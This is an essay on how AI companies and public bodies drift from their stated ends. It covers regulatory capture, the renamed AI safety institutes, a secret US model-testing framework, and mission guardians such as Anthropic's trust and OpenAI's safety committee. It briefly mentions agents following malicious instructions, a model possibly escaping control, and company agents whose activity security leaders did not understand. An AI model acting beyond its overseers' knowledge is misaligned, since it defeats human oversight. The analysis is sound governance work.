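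OpenAI had promised in September to give independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. If it dismissed the three for working closely with such evaluators, it broke a promise less than a month old, and somebody senior must have known. The public evidence does not establish that this was the reason. Whatever the motive, employees who cannot tell what they are allowed to share will share less with outsiders, and if nobody passes on a warning, the directors will not learn of the problem.

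### Scoring companies on their promises

Individual cases attract attention because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often companies keep their promises. Jennifer Wang and colleagues tried to measure this in 2025, using eight voluntary commitments that sixteen companies had made to the White House from 2023 onwards. They turned each commitment into detailed criteria and scored companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

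A company that scores zero may still protect its weights well but publish nothing, since describing its defences can help attackers. The scores therefore measure only what outsiders can check, which is less than what companies do. Unpublished safeguards still do not ease the competitor's dilemma, because a rival cannot respond to a safeguard it has no evidence of.

In Seoul, companies committed to publishing safety frameworks by February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed the commitments, and twelve had published a framework by late 2025. Lily Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A framework combining the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 per cent. Hardly any company had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk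 or specified when it would stop development.

The two studies' results should not be combined into one ranking. A developer could score 35 per cent in the second study because its framework is weak, even if it follows that framework fully, and a developer with an excellent framework might ignore it. Only the eight companies that published nothing clearly missed the deadline, and they could have done so through neglect as easily as by decision. To find knowing deviation, researchers would have to compare a company's private conduct with its promises, which would require inspectors or leaks.

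### Was the mission a facade?

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee who now works for Anthropic, made a much broader accusation in a declaration filed in Musk's lawsuit in 2025. He argued that OpenAI's Charter had always been a facade that attracted idealistic staff without restraining the company's growth. He came to this view partly because of how OpenAI's leaders had explained the exit agreements that kept former staff from criticising the company.

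If this is right, OpenAI did not drift, because the end it actually pursued was never the stated one, and those in charge knew this from the beginning. Later events alone cannot establish that, because people who lost faith in the mission in 2019 could have behaved the same way afterwards as people who never had any. Establishing it requires evidence from the early years, some of which has emerged in the dispute with Musk.

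In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI was founded, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to colleagues that the organisation should share less of its science as it came closer to building powerful AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. This partly supports Markov, because the public promise of openness served in part as advertising. But in the same message Sutskever explained that "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He had little reason to pretend about that in a private message to fellow founders.

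Greg Brockman's private notes from late 2017 are more damaging. He worried that it would be a lie to claim they were committed to the nonprofit if they set up a for-profit company three months later. OpenAI says Musk's side quoted the notes out of context. Read plainly, the notes show that Brockman doubted the legal form and knew that concealing his doubt would be dishonest. They do not show that he thought the aim of benefiting humanity was a sham, since a person can sincerely hold that aim and still want to get rich.

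The events of November 2023 also count against the strongest form of Markov's claim. If the mission had been a facade to everyone in charge, the directors would not have dismissed a successful chief executive in its name. Their defeat supports the narrower claim that the mission could not restrain the company once staff and investors opposed the directors.

Markov works for a rival, which calls for some caution, but working at OpenAI also gave Markov knowledge that outsiders lack. The early evidence fits a mixed group of founders better than a conspiracy. They seem to have believed in the benefit to humanity, been less committed to the promises of openness and nonprofit status, and known that all of these helped them hire. Recruiting with a mission also fills a company with people who take it seriously. The three dismissed researchers mention in their letter that 394 OpenAI employees had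 signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

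## How governance bodies drift

Politicians and companies can both pull a public body away from its stated end. Politicians control its budget, choose its head and can change its purpose. The companies it deals with every day know more about their products than its own staff do.

Suppose a government institute exists to warn ministers about dangerous AI models. It fails through ignorance of ends if developers show it only a weaker version of a model, because it may then falsely reassure ministers and never learn of its mistake. Its managers pursue a wrong end if they come to measure success by how many developers cooperate, and soften findings to keep them cooperating because they believe this protects the institute's work. Its director deviates knowingly by withholding an alarming result because a minister is about to announce an investment by the company that made the model.

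The duty to obey complicates these judgements. A civil servant who follows a minister's instructions can usually claim that the minister was entitled to give them, but company directors who give in to an investor usually can't make that claim.

### Regulatory capture

In regulatory capture, a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because a government can do things for them that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start up since the board's creation in 1938.

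Stigler's explanation depends on who has enough at stake to fight over a rule. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $2 a year each and brings five companies $40 million a year each. Saving $2 isn't worth a day of a customer's time, but each company could spend $10 million on lobbying and still come out well ahead, so only the companies turn up to hearings.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws on Stigler to argue against special laws for AI, because large technology companies would shape them. Dickinson prefers to rely on the general law of fraud, contract and injury. But courts mostly act after harm has happened, which is little use if the harm is permanent. Stigler's theory also does not easily explain what happened next to the airlines. In 1978 Congress opened the industry to competition over the objections of most of the large carriers and with the support of the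 board's own chairman, Alfred Kahn.

The political scientist Marver Bernstein had described a slower process in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He thought regulatory agencies went through a life cycle. A crisis angers the public and eventually leads to a law. The young agency is keen but inexperienced, and it faces companies with better lawyers. Voters assume the law has dealt with the problem, and both they and the politicians who backed it lose interest. In maturity the agency acts more like the industry's manager than its policeman, and in old age it mostly protects the existing companies, until another scandal starts the cycle again. The cycle doesn't require bribery, and most of the officials could believe throughout that they were serving the public. But Bernstein based it on a handful of American commissions, and not all later agencies have followed it.

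Accusations of capture are easy to make, because almost any regulation pleases some company. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). An accuser has to say what the public interest required, show that policy repeatedly moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry deliberately acted to cause this shift.

A chapter by Christopher Carrigan in the same book shows why the test matters. It examines the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Carrigan argues that the agency was lenient in good part because politicians wanted more oil and more revenue from drilling, and had public support for this. If so, the agency was doing roughly what its political overseers asked, although it looked like a clear case of capture because some of its staff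 had accepted gifts from oil companies.

The stricter test, which requires intent, will miss some real cases because companies seldom write down that they intend to defeat the public interest. But without that requirement, an agency that agreed with a company because the company was right could look captured.

Companies can also influence an agency without offering it anything. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has described information capture, in which companies send an agency so much technical material that only experts with time and money can follow the argument. This leaves the agency ignorant of what its end requires. James Kwak described cultural capture in his account of financial regulation before the 2008 crash. Regulators are more likely to accept a view from people they identify with, admire or know socially. This leads an agency to pursue a wrong end sincerely, as when a banking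 regulator comes to believe that whatever helps the banks helps the country.

### When rules override their purpose

Public bodies can also go wrong without industry influence. In a 1999 article on the pathologies of international organisations, the political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued that these organisations get their authority from expertise and impartial rules, and that the same rules can defeat the organisations' purpose. Staff may follow a procedure for its own sake, or apply one model to every country regardless of local conditions. They may also make exceptions until the exceptions become normal, as NASA's engineers did with damaged seals.

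The pair's later book, *Rules for the World* (2004), examines the United Nations' failure in Rwanda. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN's peacekeepers there, passed on an informant's warning that militias were preparing to exterminate members of the Tutsi minority. Dallaire planned to seize the militias' weapons, but UN officials in New York forbade the raid because it went beyond the mission's mandate. Rules about neutrality and consent had worked for peacekeepers in places where both sides wanted peace, but in Rwanda they kept the UN from protecting civilians. The genocide that began in April killed about 800,000 people.

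The officials were also cautious because American soldiers had died in Somalia a few months earlier, and powerful member states did not want another dangerous mission. The UN's staff were therefore following both their own rules and those states' wishes, and it is hard to say which did more to stop them from acting. An AI institute could likewise fail to act because of its own rules, even without political pressure, if it ran an agreed set of tests on every model and ignored dangers outside the set.

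### The Atomic Energy Commission

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. It gave the US Atomic Energy Commission, which already ran the country's nuclear weapons programme, the conflicting ends of encouraging the new industry and keeping it safe.

In 1956 a company wanted to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The commission's own committee of safety experts reported that it did not have enough evidence that the reactor could run safely there. The commissioners granted a construction permit anyway and kept the report from the public. Trade unions challenged the permit and won in an appeals court in 1960, but the Supreme Court sided with the commission in 1961, partly because the company would still have to prove the reactor safe before starting it. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

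The commission withheld other bad news too. In 1965 its scientists estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 45,000 people, and the commission did not release their work until 1973. At hearings in 1972, engineers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work. By then, few people outside the industry trusted the commission to judge safety. In 1974 Congress split it, giving responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to another agency.

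By Carpenter and Moss's test, the Atomic Energy Commission was probably not captured for much of its history, although people often describe it that way. In the 1950s it was keener on nuclear power than many electricity companies were, and Congress had to limit the companies' liability for accidents in 1957 before they would invest. Much of the commission's bias came from the law, which made it responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. Progress on promotion was easier to see, because people could count reactors but not the accidents that safety work had prevented. The commissioners who overrode their safety committee knew about its doubts, but they deviated knowingly only if they did not really expect the later safety review to settle those doubts.

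Splitting the agency did not change what its staff believed. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, a presidential commission found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the new regulator. In recent years it has become common to complain of the opposite, that the regulator blocks useful reactors for tiny reductions in risk. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that it would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. A regulator can drift towards the industry, but it can also drift towards caution if it treats the absence of accidents as its whole purpose.

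### How companies influence AI policy

One expert, interviewed anonymously for Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, compared today's AI industry to the nuclear industry of the 1950s because most credible authorities on AI policy have ties to companies or want to work for one later. The paper draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with people who worked in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industries influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

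| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| **Agenda-setting** | 15 | Steering which risks and remedies officials discuss |
| **Advocacy** | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners |
| **Academic capture** | 10 | Funding researchers or supplying their computing power |
| **Information management** | 9 | Withholding facts about models, or releasing only flattering ones |
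| **Status** | 7 | Benefiting from officials' deference to engineers and famous executives |
| **Media capture** | 7 | Influencing the press, which then influences officials |
| **Donations and gifts** | 4 | Supporting politicians who oppose regulation |
| **Information overload** | 1 | Sending officials more material than they can check |

Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They were less worried than Stigler would have been about big companies using strict rules to keep out small ones. Only three discussed this, and one of them thought regulation added little to the barrier to entry when training a model could cost a billion dollars. More interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none.

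These are informed impressions from a small group, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. When asked what AI regulation should achieve, the interviewees named 14 different goals. Almost all mentioned preventing harm, but they disagreed about the rest. This disagreement is a deeper problem for applying Carpenter and Moss's test, because it is difficult to show that a policy went against the public interest without agreement on what that interest is.

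Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for agenda-setting in six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted 15 hours of testimony by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators accepted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies need to lead it to protect American values. Sam Altman, for example, told senators that OpenAI hoped to build tools that would one day help with climate change and cancer, but said its current systems could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without mentioning that limitation.

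That example is persuasive, but others are not. Leach compares an Nvidia executive's statement at the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle with a similar remark by Senator Cory Booker, but Booker made his at the first hearing, so he can't have got the idea from that testimony. The largest estimate of AI's value, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, an academic who has called for a pause in AI development. Leach counts ten witnesses from industry but gives the total as 16 in one place and 21 in another, so it is unclear whether industry witnesses were a majority. Senators and executives may both have held ideas that were already popular.

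*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested directly for information capture. American agencies usually invite written comments before they make a rule. The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. Removing short comments, duplicates and unusable attachments left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the evidence each remaining comment cited.

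Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should have contained many references. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow companies to capture regulators.

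Their results fit the 2024 interviews quite well, because only one interview mentioned information overload and nine mentioned companies withholding information. A company that wants to withhold information from officials has no reason to fill its comments with references. Citations are also a poor measure of influence, since an official may pay more attention to a phone call from a chief executive than to a university's comment with forty footnotes. Tran and colleagues point out that companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

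*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry's influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. That may be right, but the three studies of interviews, hearings and comments each cover one part of the process, such as who talks to officials or what they say. None of them follows a company's efforts through to a policy that those efforts made worse for the public.

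### Europe postpones part of its AI law

The capture test is easier to apply in the European Union (EU), because the companies' request and the government's response were both public. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for AI systems used for sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Most of these rules were due to take effect in August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A spokesman for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, replied that there would be no pause. But in November the Commission proposed delaying the rules to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed a delay in 2026. The rules for developers of general-purpose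 models had already taken effect in August 2025.

The companies clearly wanted a delay, worked for it and got most of it. It is harder to say whether the delay hurt the public. Job applicants and borrowers have to wait at least 16 months longer for protection they were due under the law. But the technical standards for compliance were late, and without them companies might have produced a lot of paperwork and little safety. The Commission could have foreseen the late standards, since it asked for them and knew how slowly standards bodies work. The delay therefore reflects poor planning, but the public evidence is not enough to prove capture.

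### Two institutes drop "safety"

The British and American governments set up AI safety institutes in late 2023, and both dropped the word "safety" from the name in 2025.

Britain went first, on 14 February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a new team that would study criminal uses of AI jointly with the Home Office. Because Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris three days earlier, many observers thought Britain was trying to please the new American administration.

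Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and in most respects it didn't, despite the new name. The institute made no large staff cuts and continued to test new models before release. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control, which is clearly a safety problem. It also ran experiments on how well chatbots can change people's political views, although this has little to do with security in the narrow sense. The main loss was its work on bias.

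The American change went further. President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of his predecessor's AI policy in January 2025, and the institute's first director left the next month. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported in May that the institute had narrowly escaped major staff cuts. The planned name then still included "Safety", and an early draft of the announcement left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged.

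In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping systems secure, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. It would also represent the country against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) adds that its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons, and that it would look for foreign influence in rival countries' models.

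The word "demonstrable" could matter a good deal, because an institute that waited for a risk to be demonstrated could act too late. A laboratory can demonstrate today whether a model helps someone write malicious software, but it is much harder to demonstrate that a future model might escape its developers' control. The centre's work soon reflected the emphasis on foreign models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found that agents built on one of them were twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. The evaluation was useful safety research, and it also served American companies' commercial interests.

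Much of the older programme survived. In 2024, the institute had set up a taskforce to test AI for threats to national security, such as nuclear and biological weapons. The taskforce kept growing after the institute was renamed and included more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. That July, NIST, the centre's parent body, also launched a platform for grading models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

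The new remit uncomfortably resembles that of the Atomic Energy Commission, because one body must both judge an industry's products and help the industry succeed. The danger was smaller in 2025, when the centre could mislead people with a bad evaluation but could not license or forbid anything. In 2026 the government began to use its power over releases, which made the quality and independence of its tests more important.

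### America's secret testing framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order said that this framework was voluntary and did not create compulsory licences. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought the order was a good foundation for regulation, but that its main fault was that companies could ignore it.

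Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) calls this a chaotic ban on foreigners' use of Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that this should not become "the long-term default".

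The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had created an involuntary system of approval. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise called the framework voluntary "in name only". Some companies that had supported Trump's hands-off approach now missed the previous administration's rules, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

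Two of the biggest developers lost sales and objected, which fits poorly with a simple story of capture. But case-by-case decisions can create a different kind of dependence. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes interventions in individual companies without clear rules. A developer that does not know the rules has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the officials who make them up, and those officials can reward a favoured company without anyone noticing.

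On 3 August a White House official said that the government's voluntary framework for testing AI models was complete. The framework involved tests of models' hacking abilities, but the official did not immediately explain how the government would measure these abilities or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House also would not reveal who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

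Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, had already requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. It later narrowed its request to the framework's text, its legal basis, the list of "trusted partners", and the terms on which companies could join a related clearinghouse for security flaws. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September but that the administration then declined to produce the key documents.

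In its answer of 30 October, the government listed 30 records on the AI framework, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. It cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and internal advice, and said it could not release even part of any record. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list.

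Outsiders therefore don't know which models the framework covers. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose access to the models it exists to study because of a document its staff may never have seen.

### When an elected government changes an agency's purpose

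Many critics of the 2025 changes thought the institutes had abandoned their purpose. Carvao (2025) saw the renaming of the American institute as a move from long-term safety and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness.

Someone who accepts that description can still deny that the institute drifted. Voters choose governments partly to change what public bodies do. Congress had never fixed the institute's purpose in law. One administration created the institute by executive action, and the next used the same kind of authority to redirect it. The commerce secretary publicly announced the new purpose and gave reasons for it. Staff who disliked it could object or resign, but by quietly continuing the old programme they would themselves have deviated from the institute's stated end. On this view, the renaming was a legitimate revision, and Carvao's objection is to the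 new end itself.

The argument for calling it drift starts with elected politicians, who are open to capture too. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers laws as well as the agencies that apply them, so a government that rewrites an agency's purpose because an industry asked for it only formalizes the capture. Elections also give voters little say over individual agencies, and hardly anyone voted in 2024 on the remit of a small office in the Commerce Department. Others had also come to rely on the institute. Developers gave it access and foreign governments shared research with it on the understanding that it was there to find dangers.

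Both sides are partly right because they are judging different institutions. An agency that follows a lawful and public change in its instructions has not drifted, even if the change is foolish, so the American centre did not drift in June 2025. The government above it has stated ends of its own, such as protecting the public, and may be departing from those when it gives the instruction. To show that the administration did, a critic would need evidence that it changed the centre's purpose for the industry's sake, or knew that the change would leave the public less safe. Lutnick's stated reason, that the government had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", is a weak criticism of an institute that had no power to regulate anyone, but its weakness is not evidence that he had a hidden reason.

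The answer also depends on who set the purpose. Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission its two ends in 1954, separated them in 1974 and told the nuclear regulator to change its mission in 2024, each time by passing a law after public debate. A president who dislikes a purpose set by law has to persuade Congress to change it. If the president instead leaves the agency without the money or staff to do its job, the stated end stays in the law but the government is knowingly deviating from it. A purpose that rests only on executive action is easier to change honestly, so it protects the public less.

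The 2026 testing framework is harder to defend than the renaming. In June the government promised a voluntary arrangement and then forced one company to withdraw its models. It may have had good reasons, since the models' hacking abilities were dangerous and stricter control could have served the public better than the order did. The export controls also rest on a separate law. But an article in Just Security argues that a compulsory licensing system would need a legal basis that the order did not claim. If officials have in effect created such a system, the change fails the test of openness and perhaps the test of authority.

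Officials have a fair argument for hiding the tests, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass. That argument does not cover the list of participating companies, the kinds of model involved or the law that the framework relies on. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, complains that the executive branch now decides, without oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts, which companies may release their products. Allen was writing for Protect Democracy, which is a party to the lawsuit and has reason to put the matter strongly. But nobody outside the government can check the claim without reading those seven pages, or at least the parts that set out whom the framework binds and by what authority.

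## Safeguards and the failure each one answers

Imagine that an AI developer's stated end requires it to hold back a dangerous model, that its managers intend to release the model anyway, and that a guardian outside management has the power to stop them. Word of the danger has to reach the guardian in time, the guardian has to see the release as a breach of the company's end, and the guardian's objection has to prevail. If r, w and p are the chances of these steps, each given the ones before it, the guardian stops the release with probability

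r × w × p

If each chance is one half, the guardian stops one dangerous release in eight. Even perfect reporting (r = 1) would raise that only to one in four.

The chances r, w and p correspond roughly to the three failures. When an organisation is ignorant of its ends, r is low, because managers cannot tell a guardian what they don't know. When the guardian has come to share the managers' wrong end, such as staying at the frontier, w is low. When managers deviate knowingly, p matters most, because they have already heard the objection and decided against it.

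| Safeguard | Ignorance of ends | Pursuit of wrong ends | Knowing deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mission guardian** | Little help unless staff report to it | Helps if the guardian keeps its own view of the end | Helps if the people it restrains cannot remove it |
| **Agreement with a public authority** | Some help, through compulsory meetings and reports | Little help | Helps, through the threat of a lawsuit |
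| **Foundation ownership** | Little help | Keeps out investors' aims, but not devotion to the company itself | Removes some of the motive |
| **Disclosure rules and penalties** | Some help, because somebody has to look | Little help | Helps if the penalty is large enough |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Helps if staff recognise the problem | Little help | Makes concealment harder |

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

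A mission guardian is a person or body that has power over a company and is responsible for protecting its mission, not its investors. Anthropic's guardian, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic says they choose new trustees themselves, in consultation with the company. Four seats were filled in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

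The trust's main power is to elect and remove four of the seven directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's share filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, says the trust can also block important decisions, under terms Anthropic has not disclosed. Both descriptions may be right, since a body can hold a veto without setting strategy, but outsiders cannot tell which decisions the veto covers.

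Even the power to choose directors works only if the trust uses it. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), found that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela. The company's certificate of incorporation at the time let the chief executive break a tie, so the trust's directors could not outvote management while the seat was empty.

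The trustees' independence also has a weak point, because a trustee with no shares in the company can still hope for a job there, just as a regulator can hope for one at a company it regulates. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with the company before he left.

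The trust does little to remedy ignorance. Shah and Fontaine each run another organisation, and the trustees get most of their information from the company and its directors. The trustees' right to request outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports helps, but a reviewer who starts from a report may not find what it omits.

Nobody has a strong reason to complain if the trustees do too little. The trust's terms let the company sue, along with stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes that stockholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but would be unlikely to sue lax trustees who let it pursue unsafe but profitable strategies.

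A supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust. Anthropic's legal advisers, Morley and colleagues (2023), wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the required supermajority grows over time because the need for commitment increases as the technology becomes more powerful. They described the trust as "a kind of modest experiment". The certificate of incorporation does not contain this stockholder override, so loops infers that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call the override a "kill switch" for investors.

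The listing in November 2026 may have changed who can overrule the trust. According to Anthropic's October filing, the founders would receive their special share, with 50.1 per cent of the general vote, immediately before the company completed the sale. If those votes count towards the supermajority, outside investors cannot overrule the trust alone. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can do so together, the trust protects the mission better against investors than against the people who run the company. On his reading, if the trust's directors dismissed a founder as chief executive and the staff rebelled, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, the rebels would have a legal way to overrule the trust as well as a practical one.

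This balance could shift as the founders leave. Lichtenberg reports that their share lapses once the company that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. The trust is not known to have removed a director or blocked a decision, perhaps because it has never needed to or has not tried.

### Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that took investors' money and gave self-appointed guardians the power to override those investors in favor of a mission sharply at odds with profit. The first was the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the companies agreed to create an independent board with eleven seats. Unilever filled two, and the other nine directors chose their own colleagues and successors. The board was responsible for the social mission, brand integrity and charitable giving.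 Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

For two decades the Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever kept their quarrels private. By the board's account, it stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, at the board's insistence, that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because it did not want its ice cream sold in territory Israel had occupied in 1967. The chief executive added a sentence promising to stay in Israel by other means, and the board disowned it the same day. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the board and Unilever went to court. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories.

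Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the guardians hurt investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter argue that people who answer to nobody, and whose success nobody can measure, may do too much, as well as too little, which is the usual worry about guardians. Fried discloses work as an expert witness in a private arbitration related to a dispute the paper covers.

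The harm to investors was real, but its size is uncertain. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the ice cream dispute. But its shares also fell sharply in January 2022 on news that it had bid £50 billion for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business, so the dispute cannot explain the whole loss.

*Double trouble* happened because Unilever overrode the board, so the harm to the mission could instead be a sign that the guardians had too little power. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), which predates Fried and Reiter's article, argues that the main danger is a parent company whose motives differ from its subsidiary's, and that the parent should owe the subsidiary duties like those of a trustee. Both readings fit the facts. The board had enough power to start the fight but could not win it, which may be worse for a mission than having either more power or less.

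It is also unclear whether the board was serving the stated end. Fried and Reiter think it was not, because the company's historical priorities were matters such as sustainable farming and opposition to a growth hormone for cows, and its articles of incorporation describe the mission as "nonpartisan". But the articles also include a promise to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities", and a director could sincerely believe that this covered the West Bank. When a stated end is vague, appointing a guardian leaves it vague and moves the choice between readings to a different group of people, who can also get it wrong.

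Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's 2023 crisis as a second case of double trouble, since the directors put the investors' whole stake at risk and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start possible competitors. Two cases are too few to predict how the next guardian will behave. It is harder to answer their more general argument that, if only one or two AI developers have guardians, rivals without them will take up whatever profitable opportunities the guardians refuse. This is the competitor's dilemma, which a guardian inside one company cannot solve.

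### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

In the United States, a state's attorney general can take a charity to court for abandoning its purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware used this power in 2025 to obtain 20 concessions from OpenAI before they let it restructure. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) sets out the main ones.

The most important safeguards concern the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors. The committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. The Foundation is entitled to see the company's research and models and to speak to its employees. Directors must consider only the mission in safety and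 security decisions, and the attorneys general also extended this rule to everything the committee does. An unpublished document from September 2024 sets out the committee's full powers.

The attorneys general gave themselves ways to monitor OpenAI. Its senior executives must be available to meet with their offices at least quarterly, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also give 21 days' notice of any transaction that narrows the Foundation's rights, and pay for experts to examine it. These terms will matter if OpenAI sells shares to the public, as it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner.

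On paper, this is a strong answer to knowing deviation. A committee can forbid a manager from releasing a dangerous model, and officials can sue if the committee gives way for commercial reasons. The committee has used its power at least a little. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested two delays. He also said that the company had not pushed back. The company may have respected the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays the company could easily accept.

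The agreements do less to address ignorance. At a quarterly meeting in June 2026, an executive could have honestly assured the attorneys general that OpenAI's tests were under control, because the leaders responsible for security did not yet understand what the company's agents were doing. The committee's members are part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give money away. The Foundation also had no chief executive. During the July incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which would take one person 29 working weeks to read at one a minute. Without staff, the committee therefore depends on the company to tell it which ones matter.

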